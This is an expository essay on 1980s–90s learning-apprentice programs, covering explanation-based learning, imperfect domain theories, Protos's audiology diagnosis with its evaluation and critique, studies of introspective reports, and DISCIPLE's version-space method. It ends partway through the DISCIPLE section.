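# What Learning Apprentices Did When They Could Not Explain an Expert's Action

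## How a learning apprentice explains an action, and how the explanation fails

A learning apprentice is a computer program that assists an expert in ordinary work and learns from the steps the expert takes. Artificial intelligence researchers built such programs mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, for tasks as different as designing circuits and keeping a calendar. Each program used a domain theory, a set of facts and rules about its subject, to work out why an expert's step made sense. When the program could explain the step, it turned the explanation into a general rule for later use. When it could not, some programs asked the expert, while others proposed their own reasons, repaired the theory or waited for more cases. That choice determined whether a program learned the expert's own reason for the step or a different reason that also fitted it.

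Learning apprentices were a response to the difficulty of building expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement by applying a large collection of if-then rules. A knowledge engineer, usually a programmer, interviewed the specialist, wrote the rules by hand, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialist with the results. This process was slow and left errors in the rules. Specialists often cannot put into words what they do, and the vocabulary they use to explain their subject to a novice is probably too coarse for expert performance. *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems* (Rajamoney and DeJong, 1987) added that whoever writes the rules has to foresee every task and situation in which the system will use them, which hardly anyone can do in a complex domain.

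In a lecture at the main international AI conference in 1983, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell named apprenticeship as a promising line of research. Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins reviewed the same conference two years later in *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*. They quoted a definition of learning apprentices as "interactive knowledge-based consultants that directly assimilate new knowledge" from the problem-solving steps that users contribute in normal use, and added that such a program may interrupt the expert with questions when it has difficulty. The 1985 conference had two examples. One was the circuit-design assistant that Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg (1985) described in *LEAP*. The other came from Smith, Winston, Mitchell and colleagues (1985), in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, who defined a learning apprentice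 a little differently, as an interactive aid for building and refining a knowledge base. In their scenario, the program learns when the user tells it that it has missed an important inference or drawn a wrong one.

On either definition, the expert no longer has to formulate general rules. The program has to generalize from the particular case the expert handles.

### Learning a rule from one example

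A program can generalize by induction, comparing many examples and keeping what they have in common. But an expert at work may take a given step only once, and without other examples to compare it with, the program can't tell which of its many features matter. Explanation-based learning needs only one example, but somebody must supply a domain theory beforehand.

*Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1989) introduces the method with a student who looks over a teacher's shoulder during a game of Hearts, where players try to avoid winning tricks that contain hearts. Another player has led the eight of hearts. The teacher must follow suit, holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, and plays the seven. The student reasons that the winner of this trick will collect penalty points, so it is best to lose it. High cards are likely to win later tricks, so it is better to play them early. The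 seven is the teacher's highest heart that is sure to lose to the eight. This reasoning doesn't depend on the score, the number of the trick or the teacher's cards in other suits, so the student drops those details and keeps a rule: when a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card that is certain to lose it.

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli stated the procedure formally in *Explanation-Based Generalization* (1986). In their small example, which later writers adopted as the standard one, a program has to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another. The program has four inputs.

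- The **goal concept** defines what the program should learn to recognize. Object x is safe to stack on object y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y: SafeToStack(x, y) ⇔ ¬Fragile(y) ∨ Lighter(x, y).
- The **training example** is a red box, OBJ1, standing on a blue end table, OBJ2. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1.
- The **domain theory** contains three rules. Weight is volume times density: Volume(p, v) ∧ Density(p, d) → Weight(p, v × d). An object is lighter than another if its weight is less: Weight(p, w₁) ∧ Weight(q, w₂) ∧ w₁ < w₂ → Lighter(p, q). An end table weighs 5 unless there is information to the contrary: EndTable(p) → Weight(p, 5).
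- The **operationality criterion** restricts the vocabulary of the learned rule to features that appear in descriptions of examples, such as volume and density, and to simple tests such as "less than".

The last input is why the program still has something to learn even though it already has a correct definition of the goal concept. The program cannot apply that definition directly to a new pair of objects, because descriptions of objects do not list "lighter than" as a feature.

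The program first builds a proof that the example satisfies the goal concept. OBJ1, the box, has volume 1 and density 0.1, so it weighs 0.1. OBJ2 is an end table, so it weighs 5. The box is lighter than the table, so it is safe to stack the box on the table. The proof does not use the colours or the fact that OBJ1 is a box.

Next comes the generalization. The program starts again from SafeToStack(x, y), this time with variables in place of the two objects, and works backwards through the rules that the proof used. At each rule it asks for the most general condition under which that step would still go through. SafeToStack(x, y) holds if Lighter(x, y) holds. That in turn requires a weight w₁ for x and a weight w₂ for y, with w₁ < w₂. Replacing each weight by the conditions from which the proof derived it gives the learned rule:

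Volume(x, v) ∧ Density(x, d) ∧ EndTable(y) ∧ v × d < 5 → SafeToStack(x, y)

The rule no longer includes 0.1, because that number belonged to the particular box, but it still includes 5, which came from the theory. It now covers a lamp or a book as well as a box, provided the object weighs less than 5.

This rule follows from the theory, so the program could in principle have derived it before anyone showed it a box. The example gave it a hint about which consequence was worth working out and storing. An apprentice that can explain everything it sees therefore becomes faster, but it learns nothing about its subject that the theory did not already imply, so new knowledge has to come from cases the theory cannot fully explain.

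### Removing one rule

Suppose the program had no rule about the weight of end tables. It could still calculate that the box weighs 0.1, but it could not prove that the box is lighter than the table, because it would have no volume, density or default from which to get the table's weight. The goal concept can also be satisfied by proving that the table is not fragile, but the theory has no rule from which that would follow either.

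(Some reasoning programs treat as false whatever they cannot prove, a policy known as the closed-world assumption. Such a program would not stop here. Finding no proof that the table is fragile, it would conclude that the table is sturdy and that anything at all may go on top of it.)

Many additions to the theory would complete the proof. The table below lists five, with the rule the program would learn from each. The last column applies each rule to a new pair, a box of weight 8 and an end table known to weigh 5.

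| Addition to the theory | Learned rule: x is safe to stack on y if… | Box of weight 8 on an end table of weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| End tables weigh 5 | y is an end table and x weighs less than 5 | Not shown to be safe |
| OBJ2 weighs 5 (a measurement) | x weighs less than the recorded weight of y | Not shown to be safe |
| Boxes are lighter than end tables | x is a box and y is an end table | Safe |
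| End tables are not fragile | y is an end table | Safe |
| Blue objects are not fragile | y is blue | Safe if the table is blue |

All five account for the box on the table equally well. The measurement yields a more general rule than the one the program lost, since the new rule applies to any object with a known weight. The claim about blue objects is absurd to a reader who knows something about colour and strength, but the program's theory contains nothing on that subject. A preference for simple additions would not help much, because "end tables are not fragile" is as short as "end tables weigh 5" and would let the program put a piano on an end table. The person who stacked the box knows which of these considerations mattered, if any did, but the example does not contain that information.

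### Incomplete, intractable and inconsistent theories

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli divided faulty theories into three kinds. An incomplete theory lacks information that the proof requires. The stacking theory would be incomplete without its rule about end tables. An intractable theory has the information but requires more computation than the program can do. The rules of chess, for example, determine in principle whether a move wins, but no machine can work out all their consequences from the opening position. An inconsistent theory lets the program derive contradictory statements. The complete stacking theory would become inconsistent if the program were given an end table with a volume of 2 and a density of 4, because the default rule gives a weight of 5 and multiplying volume by density gives 8.

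Rajamoney and DeJong argued that these categories overlap. A theory may be incomplete or inconsistent because its author simplified it to make it tractable. A contradiction may come from a false rule, which the program should retract, or from a missing exception that would have blocked one of the two conclusions. In the end table example, the theory lacks the exception that calculated weights should override the default. They also distinguished two kinds of incomplete theory. One lacks a link, which leaves the program with a broken explanation. The other has the links but lacks detail, so the program has to make assumptions, and different assumptions lead it to several complete explanations that cannot all be true.

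Their example of that last condition is a distillation apparatus in which a mixture of alcohol and water is heated and an unknown liquid collects in a second, cold container. The theory covers boiling, vapour pressure, flow and condensation, but not the relative boiling points of alcohol and water. If alcohol boils first, its vapour raises the pressure, flows across, cools and condenses. The same process delivers water if water boils first, and a mixture if they boil at the same temperature. The program therefore has three complete proofs that the liquid in the second container will increase, and the observed increase fits all three. Only the proof that ends with alcohol describes a separation (or the one that ends with water, had the boiling points been the other way round), and the separation is what would make the explanation worth generalizing.

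An apprentice is more vulnerable to having several possible explanations for an action than to having an incomplete one. A gap in a proof stops the program, so the fault is obvious. But a program that accepts the first proof it completes won't detect that others were available, and it may generalize from the wrong one.

Rajamoney and DeJong proposed that the program design experiments to choose among its hypotheses, for instance by testing the liquid or comparing the boiling points separately. This is a good way to fill gaps in knowledge about the physical world, but it gives an apprentice only part of the explanation it needs. Testing the liquid shows what the apparatus produced, but doesn't show what the person who set it up was trying to achieve.

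### Why an action may resist explanation

When an apprentice cannot explain an expert's action, it cannot assume that the theory is at fault, as it was in the cases so far. The failure has at least four possible causes, all of which can occur in the game of Hearts.

The student may lack a fact. A student who does not know that hearts carry penalty points has no reason to expect the teacher to avoid the trick.

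The student may lack a strategy. A student who knows the rules and the scoring can explain why the teacher did not play the queen, but not why the teacher chose the seven over the four or the two, since all three would lose the trick. To explain that choice, the student must also understand that high cards are a liability later on.

The student may have misread the situation. If the student mistakes the eight on the table for a six, the seven looks as if it might win the trick, and the teacher's play looks like a blunder. The student's knowledge of the game is correct, and any new rule invented to explain the play would make that knowledge worse.

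Finally, the teacher may have made a mistake. Suppose the teacher had played the queen. It could have been a slip, but it could also have been deliberate, because in Hearts the player who takes a trick leads the next one, and a good player might accept a few points to get the lead. A student who doesn't know this tactic can't explain the card in either case, and so can't tell which it was.

Each cause calls for a different response. A program that treats every failed explanation as a gap in its theory will learn the expert's mistakes as rules. If it instead attributes every failure to error, it will discard the cases it could learn the most from.

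Smith and colleagues tried to narrow the search for a faulty rule by recording why each rule was in the system. Their apprentice served the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system of the oilfield company Schlumberger that interpreted measurements from boreholes. According to Dietterich and colleagues, when the Advisor gave a wrong answer, the apprentice excluded rules that were true by definition and considered rules with theoretical backing only if it found no other source of the error. Default rules and some others had justifications that it could check against the case. Once it had located the error, it still had to decide whether to ignore the case as a statistical outlier. If it decided to make a change, it opened an editor and the expert rewrote the rule. The records made it easier to find a bad rule but helped less when the case was misdescribed, because every rule might then be sound.

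### Stated reasons, confirmed reasons and unchecked substitutes

However an apprentice gets past a failure, it ends up with one of three kinds of reason for the action. A *stated reason* comes from the expert, as when the program asks why the box may go on the table and the expert answers that end tables weigh about 5. A *confirmed reason* is one that the program proposes and the expert accepts, such as that boxes are lighter than end tables. An *unchecked substitute* fits the action or the data, but nobody has asked the expert about it.

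These labels describe where a reason came from, but they do not guarantee that it is the right one. An expert stating a motive may misremember it or tidy it up. An expert asked to confirm that end tables are sturdy may say yes because it is true, even if sturdiness had nothing to do with the decision. An unchecked substitute may happen to be exactly what the expert had in mind. Ellman's student probably did find the teacher's reason for playing the seven, but the student never asked. Even a flawless proof shows only that the action was correct according to the theory, not why the expert took it.

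Researchers usually judged learning programs by accuracy, the share of new cases on which the program gives the right answer. Accuracy is a poor guide to which kind of reason a program has learned. Suppose there are 100 test cases, each with a box and a fragile end table of weight 5, and the box is lighter than the table in 96 of them. A rule that compares the weights gets all 100 right. A rule that any box may go on any end table gets 96 right, which most evaluations would count as a success. Without the four cases with heavy boxes, the two rules would have identical scores. A program that has learned the expert's reason can also score lower than one that has learned some other regularity. If the expert assumes that every end table weighs 5, but some weigh 3, the first program will make the same errors as the expert.

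Sometimes no set of test cases can show which explanation matches the teacher's reasoning. A Hearts player may play the highest losing card to get rid of high cards or to save low cards for later. Both motives lead to the same card in every hand, so a program would play identically with either explanation. Somebody has to ask the teacher which one is right. Explanation-based learning at least makes it possible to ask because, as Ellman notes, its background knowledge consists of direct statements about the domain, which a human expert can evaluate even before the program has processed an example.

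## Protos: asking the teacher

Protos was a program that learned to diagnose hearing disorders by questioning an audiologist about the cases it could not handle. Bruce Porter and Ray Bareiss developed it at the University of Texas at Austin in the 1980s and called it an exemplar-based learning apprentice. Protos had to explain the audiologist's diagnosis rather than a step in a procedure, such as stacking a box or playing a card. The audiologist's only goal was a correct diagnosis, so there was no hidden goal to find. Protos instead needed to know which of the patient's test results led the audiologist to the diagnosis, and how.

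Bareiss, Porter and Murray (1989), in *Supporting Start-to-Finish Development of Knowledge Bases*, argued that most subjects of interest, including medicine, are hard to formalize, so any theory of them will be incomplete, weak and inconsistent. Protos started with almost no knowledge of hearing and built its theory from the audiologist's answers. Its designers supplied a method of classification and worked out, for each part of the method, what kind of knowledge was probably missing when that part failed.

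Protos also had no definitions of the disorders. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace this approach to Wittgenstein's observation that everyday concepts such as "chair" or "bird" cannot be usefully defined by necessary and sufficient features. A program can instead represent a concept by its instances. Protos stored each past patient's whole case as an exemplar and gave a new patient the diagnosis of the most similar exemplar. Porter, Bareiss and Holte (1990), in *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains*, write that this raises the problems of how to decide that two cases are similar and how to index the exemplars so that the program can find the right one. Protos relied on the teacher's explanations for both.

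### From test results to a diagnosis

Protos first listed possible diagnoses using *remindings*, learned associations between a single feature of a case and a category. Delgado and Tijerino later adapted Protos to learn about the shapes of objects. Their paper, *Knowledge Representation and Acquisition for 3-D shape Ontologies*, describes the strength of a reminding as an estimate of p(C | f), the probability of the category given the feature. Protos based this estimate on the quality of the teacher's explanation linking the feature to the category, not on counts of patients. A better explanation gave a stronger reminding. Protos also learned negative remindings, or censors, from features that tend to rule a category out.

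The program then tried to confirm the strongest candidate diagnosis by comparing the new patient, feature by feature, with that diagnosis's most prototypical exemplar. Identical features matched at once. Where two features differed, Protos searched its knowledge for an explanation, a chain of relations showing that both provided the same evidence for the diagnosis. The overall similarity depended on how good these explanations were and how much the unmatched features mattered. If the match was imperfect, the program could move to an exemplar that might fit better by following a *difference link*, which recorded the features that separated the two exemplars. Protos showed the teacher a match if it was strong, and otherwise tried other exemplars and diagnoses until none were left.

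The teacher had to give his explanations in a fixed language made up of relations, such as "causes", "co-occurs with" and "has part", and qualifiers, such as "usually", "sometimes" and "occasionally". He could introduce any medical terms he liked, but he could connect them only with these relations. Bareiss and colleagues give an example from outside medicine, the chain "fur is consistent with mammal which has specialization dog". The restriction allowed Protos to process the answers without understanding English, and to rate how plausible a chain was from its relations and qualifiers.

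The restriction also had a drawback, as a listing from Delgado and Tijerino's version shows. Their program stored each relation with the teacher's name and a comment in ordinary English. In one relation, a roof "sometimes is inferred from" a cone, and the comment adds that the cone's form suggests a roof. The program could reason only with the relation, which records the connection but not the reason for it.

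### Three failures and their questions

Bareiss and colleagues distinguished three ways classification could go wrong. All three are explanation failures in the broad sense, because the program ends up without an acceptable account of the right diagnosis, but each prompted different questions.

| Failure | What happened | What Protos asked the teacher | What Protos stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| To classify | No exemplar matched well enough | What is the diagnosis? How does each feature that Protos cannot relate to it bear on it? | The case as a new exemplar, the explanations, and remindings derived from them |
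| To discriminate | The teacher rejected the proposed diagnosis | Was the match with the exemplar sound? Do any unmatched features of the new case rule the diagnosis out? Do other features tell the two apart? | A difference link between the two cases |
| To explain | The diagnosis was right but the match had gaps | Which feature of the new case corresponds to each unmatched feature of the exemplar, and how are they related? | Statements that two features are equivalent, or the whole case if the teacher had no answer |

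After a failure to discriminate, Protos also checked the remindings that had suggested the wrong diagnosis. It weakened or removed any reminding whose explanation it could not rebuild from its updated knowledge. Protos suggested the distinguishing features for the difference link and the teacher approved them, so these were confirmed reasons, while his answers to the open questions were stated reasons.

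The last entry in the table matters most when a teacher knows that a diagnosis is right but can't say why some difference is harmless. Protos let the teacher leave the difference unexplained and kept the patient as another exemplar of the disorder, so that it could recognize similar patients later. This is a good fallback because it spares the teacher from inventing a reason and keeps invented reasons out of the theory. But Protos then had to match later patients to the stored one by resemblance alone, and a new patient might lack whatever the teacher saw in the original.

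### The same patient, early and late in training

Bareiss and colleagues presented Protos with the same patient, called NewCase, at two points in its training. They used separate copies of the knowledge base so that what Protos learned from NewCase the first time could not help it the second time.

NewCase had eleven features. Three suggested a problem: a mild sensorineural hearing loss (one arising in the inner ear or auditory nerve), a notch at 4k (a dip in hearing around 4,000 hertz), and a history of noise exposure. Nearly all of the other eight were normal, including the speech results and eardrum movement.

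Early in training, the remindings pointed to two diagnoses, a normal ear and age-related damage to the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns vibrations into nerve signals. The normal ear ranked higher, so Protos retrieved its most prototypical normal-ear case, a patient with eight recorded features, and found all eight in NewCase. The match looked strong, even though it left three features of NewCase unaccounted for, but the teacher rejected it.

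Protos then looked for the cause of the error. It could still rebuild the explanation behind every reminding, so it left the remindings unchanged. It asked whether any of the three unmatched features was incompatible with a normal ear, and the teacher said all three were. It asked whether the normal ear had other features that distinguished it from NewCase, and the teacher named none. Protos next considered age-related damage but found no exemplar similar enough to show the teacher.

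Protos had no candidates left, so it asked the teacher for the diagnosis. He gave cochlear noise, meaning damage to the cochlea from noise. The category was new to Protos, so NewCase became the category's first exemplar. Protos then asked how the features of the case related to the diagnosis. The teacher answered, for example, that cochlear noise usually causes a notch at 4k and that it requires a history of noise. Protos inferred from the second answer that a history of noise strongly predicts the disorder. It also recorded a difference link between NewCase and the normal ear, labelled with the three features that had not matched.

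By the time Protos had seen 175 cases, the same eleven features brought up a dozen diagnoses. The two strongest were damage from age and noise together, and damage from noise alone. Protos found no match for the combination and dropped it. For noise alone, it found a good exemplar, a patient whose hearing loss was moderate where NewCase's was mild. It could match moderate to mild because the teacher had said, when discussing an earlier patient, that the two are sometimes interchangeable for this diagnosis.

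The diagnosis was now correct, and only two gaps remained in the match. First, the exemplar had "notch 4k" where NewCase had "notch at 4k", and the teacher said that the two were equivalent by definition. The second gap concerned the acoustic reflex, the contraction of a small muscle in the middle ear in response to a loud sound. One reflex measurement was normal in NewCase but elevated in the exemplar, meaning that it took a louder sound than usual to trigger the reflex. The teacher said that a normal reflex is sometimes interchangeable with an elevated one if the category is cochlear noise. Protos did not keep NewCase this time, because any future patient who matched it would match the existing exemplar equally well.

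The statement about the reflex means that patients with noise damage may have either result, not that the two results are alike. The difference is therefore no obstacle to giving both patients the same diagnosis. The word "sometimes" leaves open when this holds. The patient with the normal reflex also had a mild hearing loss, while the one with the elevated reflex had a moderate loss. An audiologist could see these as a single difference, because the reflex tends to need a louder sound as damage to the cochlea gets worse. Protos asked about pairs of corresponding features and stored two separate equivalences, so if the teacher had the connection in mind, the program did not learn it. Under those equivalences, a patient with a mild loss and an elevated reflex would fit as well as either of the real patients.

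### What the evaluation measured

The training set contained 200 cases from a large clinic, roughly the number an audiologist sees during graduate school. They fell into 24 categories, and Protos kept 120 of them as exemplars. It classified 82% of the cases correctly during training, excluding the first case of each category, which it could not have classified correctly because it did not yet have that category. Counting those 24 cases as errors lowers the figure to about 72%. Bareiss and colleagues then tested Protos on 26 new cases, and it classified all of them correctly.

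A perfect score on 26 cases is limited evidence of accuracy. A program with a true accuracy of 89% would achieve it about one time in twenty. The test cases also came from only 6 of the 24 categories. Protos discussed an average of 1.1 matches per test case with the teacher, or two or three more matches than cases, so a few times it probably reached the right answer only after the teacher had rejected an earlier match.

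Bareiss and colleagues saw growing independence in the training figures. The program discussed 3.7% of its possible matches with the expert in the first 50 cases and 1.6% in the last 50. The percentage fell because the program had more exemplars. It discussed 1.7 matches per case at the start and 1.9 at the end, so by this measure the teacher had as much work as before.

But the teacher's explanations changed during training. At first, most failures were failures to classify, and most of the teacher's explanations linked features to diagnoses. Later, most were failures to explain, and the teacher mainly told Protos which features were equivalent for a particular diagnosis. Bareiss and colleagues regarded this as progress from competence at classification to competence at explanation. For recovering the expert's reasons, the result is mixed. As Protos got better at diagnosis, it asked less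 often why a patient had the disorder, for example by asking how a notch bore on the diagnosis. Its later questions were mainly about whether features, such as two reflexes, were equivalent, and the answers explained why an old patient was a fair comparison.

The teacher often seems to have had nothing to add, judging by the number of cases Protos kept as exemplars. It kept 120, of which 24 were the first of their category. About 32 more were cases it got wrong, if it kept every one of them. According to the published algorithm, Protos kept a correctly classified case only when the teacher did not supply the missing explanation. That would account for the remaining 64, more than two fifths of all the cases it classified correctly during training. The estimate is crude, because a case that Protos got right at the second attempt may have been kept for a different reason.

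### Reich's criticisms and Bareiss's reply

Bareiss described the project in a book, *Exemplar-Based Knowledge Acquisition*. Reich (1991), in *Book Review*, praised the account as clear enough for someone else to rebuild the program but had doubts about the evidence. The designers had tested a large system in only one subject, audiology, and had not examined its many design choices individually. Reich asked whether audiology challenged Protos or suited it, whether the order of the cases affected the results, what purpose categories with only one case served, and why the largest category was missing from the test.

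In *A Reply to Reich's Book Review of Exemplar-Based Knowledge Acquisition*, Bareiss (1991) conceded that the experiments, which had taken five people two years, left many important questions open. He had chosen audiology because it was typical of the tasks Protos was meant for, an interested expert was available, and the program could be compared with a group of people. He expected Protos to do worse in subjects that lacked audiology's favourable characteristics.

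Bareiss answered that the order of the cases would profoundly affect which exemplars Protos kept, and so its speed, but should not affect its accuracy. He gave no results to support the claim about accuracy, and there is some reason to doubt it. The questions Protos asked depended on its existing knowledge, as the two encounters with NewCase show. A different order would have led to different questions, and therefore to different explanations available for later matches.

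Readers can check Reich's point about categories and the missing class against the cases, which Porter released in 1987 as the *Audiology Database*. It lists Craig Wier of the University of Texas as the expert. Ross Quinlan contributed a tidied version, the *Standardized Audiology Database*, in 1992, and Raymond Mooney used the audiology cases to test a different way of learning. Six of the 24 categories had only one training case. Bareiss replied that such categories occur naturally, and that some needed only one exemplar because the teacher's explanations were strong, while others were unfinished.

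The largest category had 48 training cases, nearly a quarter of the total, but no test cases. Bareiss explained that the expert had taken the training and test cases in the order in which patients came to the clinic, and that this diagnosis happened not to occur among the last 26. If the test patients had come at random from the same population, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand, so either the mix of patients changed or something else about the selection did. The category, cochlear loss of unknown cause, was also awkward for a program that learns from explanations, because an audiologist who makes this diagnosis can say which causes the evidence fails to support but cannot name the actual cause.

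Reich also objected that Protos treated every property of a case as a bare label. A mild loss above 2,000 hertz and a mild loss above 3,000 hertz were two unrelated features, and the program did not represent the fact that one range contains the other. Such connections had to be restored by hand, through explanations from the teacher, who could also introduce new names for old features, as with the two spellings of the notch. Reich expected that as the vocabulary grew, the explanations would become harder to maintain and matching would require much more computation. Bareiss largely agreed. He said the designers were least satisfied with the explanation component, and accepted that with a large theory, both the amount of computation and keeping the knowledge consistent would be problems. A later version of the program, CL-Protos, allowed numbers and a richer language, which Reich thought might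 increase the computation further.

The comparison with people in Porter and colleagues' account of the experiments is evidence about whether Protos could diagnose as well as a clinician, but it can't settle whether Protos did so for a clinician's reasons. Reich suggested asking an expert in audiology to assess the knowledge inside the program, which would come closer to settling that. Bareiss's reply does not take up the suggestion.

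### How well people can report their own reasons

Protos had an advantage over programs that only watch, because it got its reasons from the expert. How much this helps depends on whether experts know their own reasons, which psychologists have disagreed about since the 1970s.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for doubting people's explanations of their own choices in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They favoured the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position when giving a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by applying a general idea of what would make someone choose that way, without looking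 inward. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Such explanations are right only when the general idea happens to fit.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that reliability depends on what people report and when. People can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task, and they can often do so immediately afterwards. They start to infer and reconstruct when they are asked late, about something they never attended to, or for a general account of why they did something. On this view, many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected came from asking participants for information they had never had in mind.

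Later research supports parts of both positions. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made practically no difference to performance, but asking people to describe or explain what they were doing usually improved it. Asking for an explanation can therefore change the reasoning it is meant to reveal.

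Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected at most about a quarter of these switches. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to details that only the rejected face had. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment but first helped some participants relive the moment of choosing, step by step. Those participants detected 80% of the switches, compared with about a third without this help. Careful questioning can apparently bring out much that a plain "why?" does not.

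Training does not remove the problem, although an audiologist has thought harder about hearing loss than most people have about stockings. Jonathan Evans and colleagues (1995) asked British general practitioners whether they would prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to imaginary patients, then compared the doctors' stated policies with the information that statistically predicted their decisions. The two often differed, and doctors claimed to weigh facts that had no measurable effect on their decisions.

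### Whether Wier's answers were his reasons

Protos collected Wier's explanations at a poor moment by Ericsson and Simon's standard, because he gave them after the diagnosis and did not think aloud while studying the patient. The cases also came from another institution's files, so where a file already contained a diagnosis, he may have been explaining a different clinician's judgement.

The form of the questions also influenced the answers. Protos asked about every feature it could not relate to the diagnosis, whether or not Wier had considered it. An expert who recognized noise damage from the notch and the patient's history might never have considered the eardrum. If Protos then asked how the eardrum related to the diagnosis, he could give a medically correct link, and Protos could not distinguish it from the links that had led him to the diagnosis.

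His answer about the normal ear may be an example of this. He said that all three unmatched features, including the history of noise, were incompatible with it. That can't be literally true, because many people who have been around loud noise still hear normally. He may have meant that the three together ruled out a normal ear, or that the hearing loss did and the others fitted the picture. The program had asked whether *any* of the features were incompatible, and "all are" was the quickest answer.

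The explanations for cochlear noise are medically sounder, but they are also general. Any audiologist could say that noise damage usually causes a notch at 4,000 hertz, without having seen NewCase. This pattern made Nisbett and Wilson suspicious, but it may be innocent here, because textbook knowledge may be exactly what an audiologist uses. In that case, the general account is also the personal one. Whether the expert had actually used a connection hardly mattered for Protos, which needed true connections between findings and disorders to diagnose patients.

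The open questions still gave Protos information it could not have worked out alone. Nothing in NewCase's description indicated that the notch mattered more than the eardrum, and eight of its eleven features fitted a normal ear perfectly. Wier's answers identified the features that counted, and because the questions were open, he could give reasons that Protos had no means of proposing. A program that asks yes-or-no questions about its own hypotheses, as DISCIPLE did, can learn only the reasons it generates itself.

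Protos did little to follow up an answer. Bareiss and colleagues called it a "lazy evaluator" because it simply added a new statement to its knowledge, and any problem came to light only if a classification later went wrong. They were building a second program, KI, to work out the consequences of a new statement at once. In their example, an engineer adds to a botanical knowledge base that some seeds contain no endosperm, the tissue that feeds the embryo. KI infers that the embryo will starve. The engineer objects that it survives, and KI then asks whether the embryo gets its nutrients from photosynthesis, which is true of some plants. A similar exchange about the acoustic reflex might have established when a normal result and an elevated one are interchangeable. But KI needed a large body of knowledge to do this, and Protos had none at the start, when it asked its most revealing questions.

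A simpler follow-up would have needed no theory. Wier said that cochlear noise requires a history of noise. Protos could have shown him the same patient some weeks later with the history removed and asked for a diagnosis. If he still diagnosed noise damage from the notch, the requirement he stated had not guided him. A changed diagnosis would have shown that the history mattered to his decision.

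## DISCIPLE: proposing reasons and testing analogies

DISCIPLE was a learning apprentice that searched its own knowledge for facts that might justify an expert's solution, then asked the expert which ones did. The computer scientists Yves Kodratoff and Gheorghe Tecuci developed it in the second half of the 1980s. They applied a first prototype to loudspeaker manufacturing in *DISCIPLE-1* (1987). The expert gave the program a task, such as attaching one part to another, and the operations that would accomplish it. From that single case, DISCIPLE had to work out which other parts and materials the same operations would work for.

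Unlike Protos, DISCIPLE started with facts about parts and materials, and the expert could answer most of its questions with yes or no. This was less work for the expert than composing explanations, but the program could use only reasons that its facts already contained in some form.

Those facts covered some parts of the subject better than others. Tecuci and Kodratoff (1989) explain in *Multi-Strategy Learning in Nonhomogeneous Domain Theories* that the program's method depended on how well its theory covered the example. If the theory was complete, DISCIPLE built a proof and generalized it, as in the stacking example. If the theory was weak, it combined explanation with analogy and with induction from several cases.

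### Searching for a justification

In the running example from the work on DISCIPLE, the expert has to attach a ring to the part of the loudspeaker that holds the chassis and the membrane. The expert solves this by applying a glue called mowicoll to the ring and then pressing the ring onto the assembly.

A complete theory would include the effects of applying and pressing, and the program could use these to prove that the ring ends up attached. The weak theory was a network of facts about objects, giving their types, properties, and relations to one another, and it did not include the effects of actions.

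DISCIPLE searched the network for links between the objects the expert had mentioned. It showed the expert each link and asked whether the link justified the solution. The expert accepted two, that mowicoll glues the ring and that mowicoll glues the assembly, and rejected a third.

The rejected link came from the same store of facts as the other two, so the expert was rejecting it as irrelevant, not as false. The program could not have worked this out alone. The ring and the assembly do both belong to a loudspeaker, and a rule that included this fact would fit the example, but the rule would be useless for gluing anything else.

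The accepted links do not amount to a proof, because they leave out the pressing, the order of the two operations and the state of the surfaces. In *The Central Role of Explanations in DISCIPLE*, Kodratoff and Tecuci (1989) call the reasons the user has validated "(almost) sufficient conditions" for using the solution. The rest of the method was a way of finding the missing conditions.

### An upper and a lower bound

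DISCIPLE next replaced the particular objects with variables, which gave the rule "to attach x to y, apply z to x and press x onto y." It then had to decide what x, y and z could stand for. The example fit a rule about mowicoll only, a rule about adhesives in general, and a rule about anything that glues both parts.

DISCIPLE kept track of such possibilities by adapting a technique from Tom Mitchell's 1978 doctoral thesis. A *version space* is the set of all conditions that fit the examples so far. A program can store just the most specific and most general of these conditions and treat everything between them as still possible. It widens the specific condition to include any case outside it that the expert accepts, and narrows the general condition to exclude any case inside it that the expert rejects. If the two ever coincide, only one possible condition remains.

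For the gluing rule, the lower bound described just what the expert had done:

x is the ring ∧ y is the assembly ∧ z is mowicoll ∧ z glues x ∧ z glues y

The upper bound kept the two accepted links and dropped everything else:

z glues x ∧ z glues y

The expert's answers about the three proposed links cut the number of possible conditions by a factor of eight. Suppose the network can describe each of the three objects at four levels of generality, so that mowicoll is also an adhesive, a material and a "something". There are then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to describe the objects. Each link might or might not belong in the condition, which multiplies the total by 2³ = 8, so a single example leaves 512 candidates. The expert's three answers settle which links belong, leaving 64. A program that learned only by comparing examples would have needed more of them to get that far. To discover that the third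 link was irrelevant, for instance, it would have had to see the solution succeed where that link did not hold.

The upper bound went far beyond the evidence, since one ring and one glue hardly show that anything that glues two parts can join them. Kodratoff and Tecuci argued that such overgeneralization, which most work on induction tries to avoid, is harmless, useful and even necessary when a user is present. Cases that satisfy the upper bound but not the lower one are uncertain, so DISCIPLE could ask the expert about them. If it had used only the lower bound, it would have had no uncertain cases to ask about.

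### Neoprene and adhesive tape

The program looked through its network for other objects that satisfied the upper bound, and used them to construct solutions analogous to the expert's. (CELIA, another apprentice, reused past cases without asking anyone whether the comparison was sound.)

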